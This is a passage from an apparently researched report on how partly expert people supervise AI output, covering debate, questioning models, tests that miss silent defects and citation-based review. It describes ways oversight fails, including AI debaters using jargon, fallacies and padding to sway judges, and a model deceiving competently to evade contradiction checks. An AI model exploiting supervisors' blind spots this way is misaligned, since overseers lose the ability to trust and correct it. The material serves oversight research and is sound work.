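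The technology specialists treated the articles like technical documentation. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026; Bojinov is one of the researchers) describes how the specialists cut "marketing spin", made articles too short to do well in search engines, and removed the lines that invite readers to take the next step. These cuts were false rejections, because the material suited the task. One data scientist admitted to not fully understanding the AI's suggestions and said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

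In an interview with Charter, a publication about work, Bojinov gave a slightly different account. He said that people who use AI in an area they don't understand perform "at the baseline of the model", and that they might catch blatant mistakes but can't improve the text. Harvard Business Review likewise reports that many technologists copied and pasted the AI's suggestions. Some people may have pasted the text and others made it worse, but the two accounts lead to different conclusions about the marketers. If the technologists' 3.4 was roughly what the AI would have scored alone, the marketers added half a point. If the technologists made a good draft worse, the marketers may just have left it alone.

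A score for unedited AI articles, the deference baseline, would help settle this, but none of the accounts of the experiment gives one. Without it, IG can't tell whether it needs marketers to improve the AI's drafts or could publish the drafts as they are.

The groups were also small. If half of each group had AI, only six analysts and 13 marketers did. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is a guess, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between analysts and marketers would extend about 0.7 points in each direction. Their near-tie would then be compatible with a real gap as large as the one between the technologists and the marketers.

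The experiment measured the quality of the articles, not how many AI errors people caught. Writing skill may be a poor predictor of error detection. A data scientist at a trading firm might have been more likely than a marketer to notice if the AI had misstated how a derivative works. The technologists were new to writing for customers, but some may have been adjacent experts, or better, on the financial content.

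### Security as an unfamiliar specialty

Software has a similar division between general skill and specialist knowledge. A programmer can write working code for years without learning how attackers break into it. AI assistants now write security-sensitive code for people who never studied security.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) is an influential early experiment on this, from a time when AI coding assistants were much weaker. In it, 47 people worked on a set of programming tasks with security risks. Of these, 33 were randomly assigned an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the internet. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals, and they did not need to know anything about security to take part. The group therefore included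 beginners as well as capable programmers who were new to security.

| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify the sender | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

The results were mixed on another task, in the programming language C. On every task, people with AI rated their answers as more secure on average than people without it did. The difference was especially large among people whose encryption code was insecure. Those who had used AI gave their code an average security rating of 3.5, compared with 2.0 for those who had not.

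These percentages are imprecise because each person in the group without AI accounts for seven percentage points. Perry and colleagues also ran an analysis adjusting for programming experience, student status and whether people had taken a security class. After correcting for multiple tests, they found that the AI made no significant difference on any single task. Across all tasks, it roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but this result was just short of significance (p = 0.056). Never having taken a security class had almost the same estimated effect (p = 0.049), so knowing the specialty seems to have mattered about as much as having the AI.

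People with security experience were also warier of the AI on some tasks. They copied 9% of its suggestions for the encryption task and 7% for the database task, while people without that experience copied 22% and 25%. The two groups copied at about the same rate on the message signing and restricted folder tasks.

### What has changed since 2022

Another early experiment, by Sandoval and Pearce (2023), found a smaller effect. Fifty-eight student programmers built a shopping list in C, and those with AI help introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without it. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their C task, so differences in task and language may explain much of the disagreement.

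The security gap that Perry and colleagues measured is probably out of date, because AI models have improved a great deal since then. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that when an earlier test of GitHub's Copilot assistant was repeated in 2023, the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that between October 2024 and September 2025, the share of vulnerabilities that models found and fixed in a set of programs rose from about half to 75–80%. It also found that AI-written code was about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as code written by developers.

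However, people may still be bad at noticing the errors that remain. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some software researchers hope people can check AI-written assertions instead of the much longer programs they describe.

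The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, a catch rate of 49% and a false rejection rate of 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. One example concerned a program that lists the items two lists share, with each item appearing once. The incorrect assertion failed only when the first list contained a shared item twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it realised it was wrong, although 92% of those who saw the correct version recognised it as correct.

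Programming experience did not predict accuracy in this study, nor did skill in Python or experience of writing assertions. Earlier research on security is mixed. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes a study of password storage in which years of Java experience had no significant effect on security, and a study of 307 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in which results did differ with years of experience. Years of programming are probably a poor guide because they don't show what kind of programming someone has done, and a person can build web pages for ten years without working on encryption.

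### Learning a new tool with AI

A developer who starts as an adjacent expert could become a task expert through practice, but using AI may slow this down. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Most were freelance or professional developers, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A random half of the participants could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full correct answer to both tasks.

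Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged about 50%, compared with about 65% for the others, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions that required finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is a large part of supervising AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for the developers with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and fixing them forced people to learn it. A developer who delegates the coding gets working code but misses this feedback, so they may remain an adjacent expert even after using Trio for months. When the AI later makes a mistake with Trio, they will have little experience of what such mistakes look like.

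The effect seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Four people had it write all the code and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code. They averaged 24% and took the longest, at 31 minutes. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65%, about the same as people with no AI. Two people had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the answer, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been stronger programmers.

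The experiment lasted about an hour and participants were not asked to check faulty AI code, so the effect on supervision is inferred from the quiz. The participants who used AI seem to have been partly aware of the effect on their learning. They reported learning less than the others did, and some said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

An employer would find these gaps hard to see in finished work. Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output with very different skills, depending on whether they used AI alongside practice or in place of it. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and linked them to the entrants in supervised, in-person contests that ban AI. The patterns were consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who had practised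 with AI and excluding those who had let it replace practice. Employers may similarly have to test developers without AI to find out whether they can check AI code.

### Faults that pass the tests

Programmers increasingly hand whole tasks to AI agents, which change files, run tests and correct their own mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well 36 people oversaw such an agent. Six rated themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. The work was ordinary programming with no unfamiliar specialty, so the study compares levels of skill at the task and does not single out experts from a neighbouring field.

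Each participant did six short tasks for a gym's software, such as adding up members' bills. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing the code over, they also had to run a set of checks, which the researchers told them covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the checks on two, and had a silent defect on the other two, meaning a fault that the checks did not detect.

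Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate was 17% among beginners, 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but skill at the task clearly seems to have helped. Experience with AI agents did not predict success.

Most people who missed a defect had made some effort to check the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

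| How far the checking got | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect as a result | 26 |

People found and fixed two further defects in other ways. Attempts most often failed near the start. In 23 attempts, people made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, they examined a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In five attempts, participants ran the right test but didn't realise that its output revealed the defect.

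Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a defect in place. In one task, the agent had to merge overlapping gym classes, but it also wrongly merged classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Only one in 12 participants fixed this, yet average confidence was 4.08. In the billing task, where the agent ignored refunds, nine in 12 fixed the defect and average confidence was 4.50. Across all six tasks, the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75%, but average confidence ranged only from 3.83 to 4.50.

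Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, mainly because their checks were better targeted. They did not check noticeably more, and their confidence barely changed. Seeing code fail also seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so this contrast needs a larger test.

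The researchers planted the faults in short tasks with little at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered. But the instructions listed every requirement, so a careful reader had the information needed to find each fault. Someone overseeing code in an unfamiliar specialty often has no such list.

### How familiar checks create false assurance

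These studies suggest how a capable programmer can approve faulty code after testing it. In Perry and colleagues' folder task, for example, the program had to open files in a folder called "/safedir" and refuse all others. One participant asked the AI for code to open a file, then told it to refuse files outside the folder. The AI wrote code that checked whether the file's address started with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it.

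A programmer testing this code would probably first open a file inside the folder, which works. They might then request a file with a completely different address, which the code would refuse. These results would reasonably make the programmer more confident. However, an address can start with "/safedir" and then use two dots to step back out of the folder, and a shortcut inside the folder can point to a file elsewhere. A security specialist would try both, but a programmer who has never heard of these tricks has no reason to, and may not feel that any test is missing.

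How much a pass should raise a supervisor's confidence depends on how many faulty outputs their checks miss. Suppose that 10% of outputs are wrong and all the correct ones pass. If a specialist's checks miss a tenth of the wrong ones, an output that passes has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If an adjacent expert's checks miss half, the chance is about 5%. If a novice's checks miss nine tenths, it is about 9%, barely below the 10% chance without checking. All three see the same passed tests. The adjacent expert has reason to be more confident after a pass, but will be overconfident if they trust it as much as a specialist could.

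Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. If the adjacent expert's tests can't expose half of the faults, the chance stays at about 5% after ten more tests. Tests may also become less informative as agents improve. An agent that runs the usual tests and fixes whatever fails removes the faults those tests would reveal, so the faults left for the supervisor are more likely to be ones the usual tests miss. Asking the agent to write the tests, as one participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues did, may not solve this either. If the agent got the refund rules wrong in the code, it could easily make the same mistake in the tests.

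There is good evidence that people run checks that can't expose the fault. The evidence that passing checks makes them more confident is weaker, because Dissanayake and colleagues did not compare people who had the checks with people who had none. One participant did say that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In a roughly parallel study by Kaufman and Murali, programmers were more confident, but no more accurate, when an assertion came with a comment that described it incompletely than when it came with no comment (mean confidence was 4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

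Familiar checks can also make supervisors reject good work. IG's technology specialists judged the AI's articles by the standards of technical writing, such as brevity and directness. The articles suited their purpose but didn't meet those standards, so the specialists cut parts that should have stayed. The programmers had the opposite problem, because their tests passed code that should have failed. In both cases, people used checks that worked well in their own field and had no obvious way to tell that the task required different ones.

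A supervisor can partly guard against this by asking, for each check that passes, which faults would have made it fail. In the folder example, this would show that neither test used an address that starts in the right place and leads somewhere else. But supervisors can only list the faults they know about, and an expert from a neighbouring field will not know them all. Organisations that test such supervisors with planted errors should therefore include faults that get past the checks the supervisors normally run.

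## Choosing what help to give the supervisor

An organisation that can't send every output to a task expert can try to help its existing supervisor by letting them question the AI, showing them a debate between two AI systems, or pointing them to the evidence behind an answer. Researchers have mostly tested such help on members of the public, so its effect on people who are partly competent is hard to predict. Only one of the experiments below clearly involved adjacent experts, who were law students reviewing debt cases for the first time.

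Help can also make checking worse. In Shi and colleagues' study, for example, raters corrected fewer of an AI's errors after seeing its candidate answers. Any form of help is therefore worth giving only if supervisors catch more wrong outputs with it and end up more accurate than if they had accepted every output.

### Questioning the model

The simplest help is a conversation with the AI. Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 with a chat model that is now very outdated. Some participants answered exam questions, many from specialised subjects. Others had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

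| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, using the best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants learned to ask for relevant facts before asking for an answer. They also put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between so that one reply did not influence the next. However, they saw the correct answer after every question, which real supervisors rarely do, and this helped them work out which tactics worked. With the conversations, participants' average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

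A larger experiment had a less encouraging result. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered, questioned an older OpenAI model, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and their instructions included the tactics Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers.

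Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, for a total of 192 errors. Participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of them, a catch rate of 38%, but this overstates how well they checked. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model happened to support the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the conversation had little to do with the success, for instance because the participant learned nothing useful or seemed to have chosen the opposite of what they intended. In the other 40, about a fifth of all the errors, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both.

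Their overall score implies that participants also failed to accept about 18% of the model's correct answers. Since the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, these losses outweighed the gains. Offering a £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

Catching contradictions may also become less useful. Recchia and colleagues point out that the tactic would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently. It also requires no knowledge of the subject, so a novice can do it about as well as an adjacent expert.

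### Answering what one knows and accepting the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data to find out why the earlier participants had beaten the model. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering wrongly. They were also less likely to be right if they sent more than one message. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This would have raised their scores even if they were no good at judging the model's answers.

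The message counts are weak evidence for this, because people probably talk for longer about harder questions whatever their strategy. The same pattern did not appear on the story questions, where people may have contributed in another way, such as by searching the text for words the model had mentioned. But the explanation fits the failure of the later experiment, whose questions were chosen to be difficult for people without specialised knowledge, so such people had few answers of their own to contribute.

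An adjacent expert has more to contribute, so they could do well by answering the questions they know and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. Suppose an AI gets 60 of 100 questions right, and an adjacent expert knows the answers to 30 of the 100. If the AI is as accurate on those 30 as on the others, it gets 42 of the remaining 70 right, so the expert and the AI together get 72 right.

Now suppose the same person wrongly believes they know another 60 answers and is right on only 40% of them. They get 30 right from real knowledge, 24 of the 60 they only think they know, and 6 of the ten they leave to the AI. The total is 60, no better than the AI alone. They know as much as in the first case but have misjudged which answers they know.

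The mistake does more harm as the AI improves. If the AI were right on 90 of the 100 questions, a supervisor who accepted every answer would score 90. The one who knew their limits would score 93, and the one who didn't would score 63.

A supervisor should therefore overrule the AI only on the kinds of question they get right more often than it does, however sure they feel.

### Looking things up

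The participants who questioned the model had no other source of information. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on much the same subjects and let them search the internet. For each question, participants recorded a first impression and read an answer written by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They then did about 20 minutes of research, without other AI systems, and gave a final answer.

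Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. This also happened in a second wave of the study, in which participants earned $15 for most of the questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the answer.

A conscientious supervisor could check the facts in an AI's explanation and still be misled. Suppose software wrongly reports pneumonia and explains that pneumonia causes fever and often appears in the lower part of the lung. The emergency physician looks up both claims and finds that they are true. But they would also be true if this patient had a collapsed lung, so confirming them doesn't support the diagnosis. It would be more useful to look up something that differs between the two conditions, but a physician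 from another specialty may not know what that is.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without the list. In the first wave, they did significantly worse than the others, by about two points. The subject experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert, so participants may have wasted much of their time on the rest.

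Some participants had worked or studied in medicine or law, but their experience made no significant difference to the results. This is weak evidence about adjacent experts, because only 16 people reported medical experience and 10 reported legal experience, and the analysis tested whether they did better across all 48 questions. A medical student's advantage on the surgery questions could easily disappear in an average that included contract law and Lojban.

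### How debate works

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question. Each makes an opening statement, and then they respond to each other over several rounds. The supervisor acts as judge, reads the exchange, can sometimes ask questions, and picks an answer. Debate's proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would give the side with the right answer an advantage even when the judge could not have found that answer alone. Developers could then train AI systems to win debates, which would reward the systems for arguments that survive criticism.

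Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half of the time. Two early experiments used science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not, except for short, software-verified quotations that the debaters chose to show them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, many of them from a university debating team, and 74% with a single human adviser. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Debate between AIs did have an advantage in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single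 adviser and 60% with no help.

The judges in these experiments lacked a text that they could have understood. An emergency physician, by contrast, can see the whole X-ray but can't interpret it as well as a radiologist. A debater could point out the edge of a shadow, but would have no equivalent of the confirmed quotation to establish what the shadow is. A closer match to the experiments would be a physician who has to rule on a drug interaction and can follow the relevant study once someone shows it to them.

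### Debating people who already have a view

An adjacent expert usually starts with some opinion, and two recent experiments tested debate on people who already held opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged whether claims about the disease were true. They answered once, took part in either an AI debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser, and then answered again. The debaters and advisers had access to reference sources.

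Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it about the same. But the average for the single adviser conceals a large effect, which appears when the sessions are divided by whether the adviser was right:

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

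After hearing a wrong adviser, people with mainstream beliefs were right in 29% of sessions, compared with 47% for sceptics. The reason is unclear, and with so few people in each group, a few individuals could account for much of the gap. People with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debates (9%) than in sessions with a single adviser (23%).

These judges caught 37% of wrong advice and rejected 16% of correct advice, nearly the same rates as the people who questioned a model in Recchia and colleagues' first study. Yet the judges finished 11 points above the score for accepting all the advice, while Recchia and colleagues' participants finished four points below it. The difference comes almost entirely from the advisers' accuracy, since the judges' adviser was right about half the time and the participants' adviser was right three quarters of the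 time. Accepting all the advice from an adviser that is wrong half the time is an easy baseline for debate to beat, and most AI products are much more accurate than that. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which people did better with a method of this kind than with a modern model that argued for its own best answer.

Suppose a workplace uses an AI whose answers are right 90% of the time, and a judge who doesn't know which answer the AI prefers is right after 70% of debates. Replacing the AI's answers with the judge's would lower accuracy to 70%. If the judge's verdicts were used only to accept the AI's answers or send them back, about 4.5% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 10% if nobody checked. But the judge would send back 34% of the AI's work, and nearly four fifths of that would be correct.

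Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on less familiar subjects. They chose ten scientific and technological developments and arranged each condition so that about half the judges held a correct general belief about the topic and half held a false one. A judge might believe, for instance, that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Judges then chose between two more specific statements, such as that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, or that it only supported early research.

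Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51% to 49%. The gain within the debate group was statistically significant, but that group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. With about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, a rough 95% interval for the difference between their final scores runs from 6 points in favour of the single adviser to 24 points in favour of debate. In another condition, judges who read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

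After a debate, judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. They were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. These ratings could help an organisation decide which verdicts to recheck, although about a quarter of the confident verdicts were still wrong.

The same study asked AI models to choose between the statements without a debate or an assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, which served as the "weaker" judges, were each right about 85% of the time. A person who copied either model would have done far better than the people who judged debates. Debate has not yet made people reliable supervisors on these questions, though it is still worthwhile because it is meant for checking systems that nobody has good reason to trust.

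### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

A judge who can't evaluate the substance of an argument may respond to its style instead. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick. It padded its case with extra words, used professional-sounding jargon, reasoned fallaciously, or kept returning to the facts it had presented first. This side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 judges read one debate but none of the original stories.

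The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four tricks were similar, but there were too few judges to establish an effect for any single trick. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict in the intended direction, so the result shows the effect selected tricks can have, not how often AI systems would use them unprompted.

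The judges were right in about 52% of all the debates, and they did no better when neither side used a trick, so manipulation was not their only difficulty. Accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another. Judges were right more often when the true side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%), but the speaking order was fixed within each story. With only four stories, the true side may have spoken first in the easier ones.

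Of the 88 judges who correctly identified the side using a trick, 48% voted for that side, compared with 63% of the other judges. Recognising the trick may have protected them. However, they identified the side after voting, so some may have judged it manipulative because they had already rejected its argument.

Two exploratory results hint that a little relevant experience could be worse than none. Judges who said they were very familiar with detective stories and mystery puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who reported little familiarity (p = .048). Judges with moderate experience of judging debates also seemed to follow the tricks more than those with little or a lot of it (p = .077).

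Both hints are weak evidence. The first barely meets the usual threshold for significance, and the second misses it. Liu and colleagues looked at four kinds of self-reported experience and two outcomes, and eight independent comparisons would produce at least one result below .05 by chance about a third of the time. They also didn't test the judges' skill, and people who read a lot of detective fiction are hardly comparable to physicians from a neighbouring specialty. The results are a reason to test debate on real adjacent experts, especially with jargon from their own field.

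Recchia and colleagues tried a much shorter form of debate that organisations could add to an ordinary chat. Before questioning the model, half the participants in their first study read one argument it had written for each answer. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate than the others when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They were less well calibrated, mainly because the others put more confidence in a model that was usually right. The improvement on wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis, and all the participants had little relevant knowledge, but the method takes little enough effort to be worth testing on adjacent experts.

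### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises reviewers to record their own judgement first, and some evidence supports this. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working with an AI did worse if they saw its answer and reasons before trying the problem themselves. One participant in their own study said that asking the model for facts before asking for its answer "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

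Writing down an initial answer is not enough, however. Recchia, Rahman and Carro and their colleagues all asked every participant to give one, so their experiments can't show whether it helps. They do show how easily people abandon it. In the COVID-19 study, judges started with the right answer in 140 sessions where a single adviser argued for the wrong one. They still had the right answer at the end of only 49% of those sessions.

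In these studies, the first answer was often little more than a guess. An answer based on research might be harder to shift and more useful to compare with the AI's. Recchia and colleagues had ten more people research all 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw the AI's answers first, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer first may have pulled both strong and weak researchers towards the middle. But the ten were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the main study's participants in other ways.

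Independent research can also make agreement between the person and the AI useful evidence that they are right. If a person is right on 73% of two-option questions, an AI is right on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 62% of the questions and be right on 89% of those. The real figure would be lower than 89%, because people and AI systems tend to find some of the same questions hard. If the AI's answer shapes the person's research, their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

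Forming a considered view first may also make it harder for an adjacent expert to accept a correct answer from the AI. A sensible compromise would be for supervisors to record a first view only on the judgements they have practised. Before opening the software's reading, the emergency physician could write down what the patient's fever, cough and oxygen level suggest, and decide later what the shadow is. None of these studies tested this.

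### Pointing to the evidence

The best evidence that help can work for adjacent experts comes from a legal task. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can grant the creditor a default judgment. Staff must first check that the creditor's documents meet a list of legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, research attorneys have about four minutes per case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and another 10% should have led to a smaller award.

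The team then built an assistant to check each requirement. It finds the relevant pages in the case file, which averages about 55 pages, and extracts the key passages. It discards any quotation it can't match to the original documents. Finally, it recommends whether to treat the requirement as met and explains why, with links to the highlighted passages.

The study's participants were 66 law students who knew legal terms and documents but had never reviewed debt collection cases. After 80 minutes of training, they had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant, and both groups had a checklist of the seven requirements. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and spent 26% less time on each requirement.

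Five of the requirements had defects for students to find. The table shows how many each group found in 204 case reviews:

| Requirement | Defects | Found alone | Found with assistant | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 32 | 29 | 31 | 78% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 85% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 90% | 91% |
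| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 86% | 95% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 88% | 93% |

Students found 67 of the 89 defects alone and 75 with the assistant, with most of the improvement coming from a single requirement. The assistant made a larger difference to false alarms. The accuracy figures imply that students working alone wrongly objected to about 11% of the requirements that were met, and students with the assistant to about 6%. People who are new to a task may object because they can't find the evidence, and a link to the right page solves that problem. This is encouraging for adjacent experts, who also rejected a lot of correct work in the X-ray experiments.

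Finding a defect in a creditor's case is different from catching an error by the AI. The assistant's recommendations were right about 93% of the time, averaged over the seven requirements. Worledge and colleagues report that students using the assistant caught most of the wrong ones, but accepted some errors that students working alone had avoided. The overall scores imply that they also overruled between 3% and 7% of the correct recommendations. Their average accuracy was about 94%, one point higher than if they had accepted every recommendation. That difference could be chance, but these students at least seem to have avoided the losses found in many of the other experiments.

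The study can't isolate the effect of the citations, because one group had recommendations, explanations and citations, and the other had none of these. A third group, with recommendations but no citations, would have shown whether the citations helped students catch the assistant's mistakes or the students just benefited from an accurate assistant. Other law students produced the answer key, following detailed guidelines and settling disagreements by majority vote, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the key. No experienced court attorneys took part under the same conditions, so it is unclear how close the students came to task experts.

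Still, the pattern of gains makes sense, because a citation can only show readers where the evidence is, and they have to judge what it means. The assistant helped most where students had to find a particular fact in a long file, such as an address or a date, and could confirm it at a glance. Tracing who has owned a debt requires more reasoning, and students found three of the six defects there with or without help, though six is too few to prove anything.

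Citations are also less useful for checking claims that something is missing. A student can click through to a signed declaration that the assistant says is in the file, but if it says there isn't one, the student has to search the file to be sure.

The assistant succeeded where Recchia and colleagues' lists of research questions failed, perhaps because it did the searching itself. The citations saved people work, whereas the lists added more, much of it unhelpful. The Los Angeles students were also checking facts in a closed set of documents, while participants who searched the internet had to decide which sources were relevant and what they implied, which is harder for anyone who doesn't know the field.

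Liu and colleagues suggest that it might also help to direct judges of debates towards certain kinds of evidence. People who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave an explanation. But the pattern depended on the story. In one about a stolen necklace, where heel marks were an important clue, 29 of 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of 16 others. In another about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. A general instruction to concentrate on physical evidence would have helped in the necklace story but not in the quarterback one. Giving better directions requires knowing which evidence matters in the case at hand, and that usually takes a task expert or a very good AI.

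### Matching the help to the gap

An adjacent expert may lack time, knowledge or skill, and each gap calls for different help. If an emergency physician doesn't have time to find last year's X-ray in the patient's records, the software could display it next to the new one. If the physician doesn't know that two drugs interact, a link to the relevant guideline could supply that fact, and a debate might bring it out if the AI had overlooked it. But if the physician can't tell early pneumonia from a partly collapsed lung, they lack a skill that none of the help described here has been shown to supply, and more explanation could make a wrong reading more persuasive.

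The choice of help also depends on the type of error the AI makes. Links to evidence make it easier to notice that the AI has misquoted a document or taken a figure from the wrong page. They may help little when the AI quotes accurately but draws the wrong conclusion, and the accurate quotation may even make the conclusion look better supported than it is.

An organisation can find out which of these it faces by running a small trial before it adopts any help. Some supervisors would check AI outputs with no help, some with the help, and some with a simpler version, such as a bare recommendation without links. The outputs should include planted errors of both kinds, misquotations and wrong conclusions from accurate quotations, because catching the first kind is little evidence that a supervisor can catch the second. The supervisors in the trial should be the people who will do the job.

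## Combining partial judgements and referring work to a task expert

Some supervisors lack a skill that no amount of help will give them. An organisation can still use the judgements they make well and send the rest of the work to someone else.

### Ruling answers out

A specialist can often rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one, as a cardiologist can rule out heart disease. Yin and colleagues call this judgement a complementary label, which marks one particular answer as wrong but doesn't identify the right one.

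They use these labels to estimate how often an AI is right on multiple-choice questions that no single person can answer. Each option falls within one specialist's field. For each question, the organiser picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, and a "no" rules out one option. After a "no", the organiser checks whether the AI chose that option.

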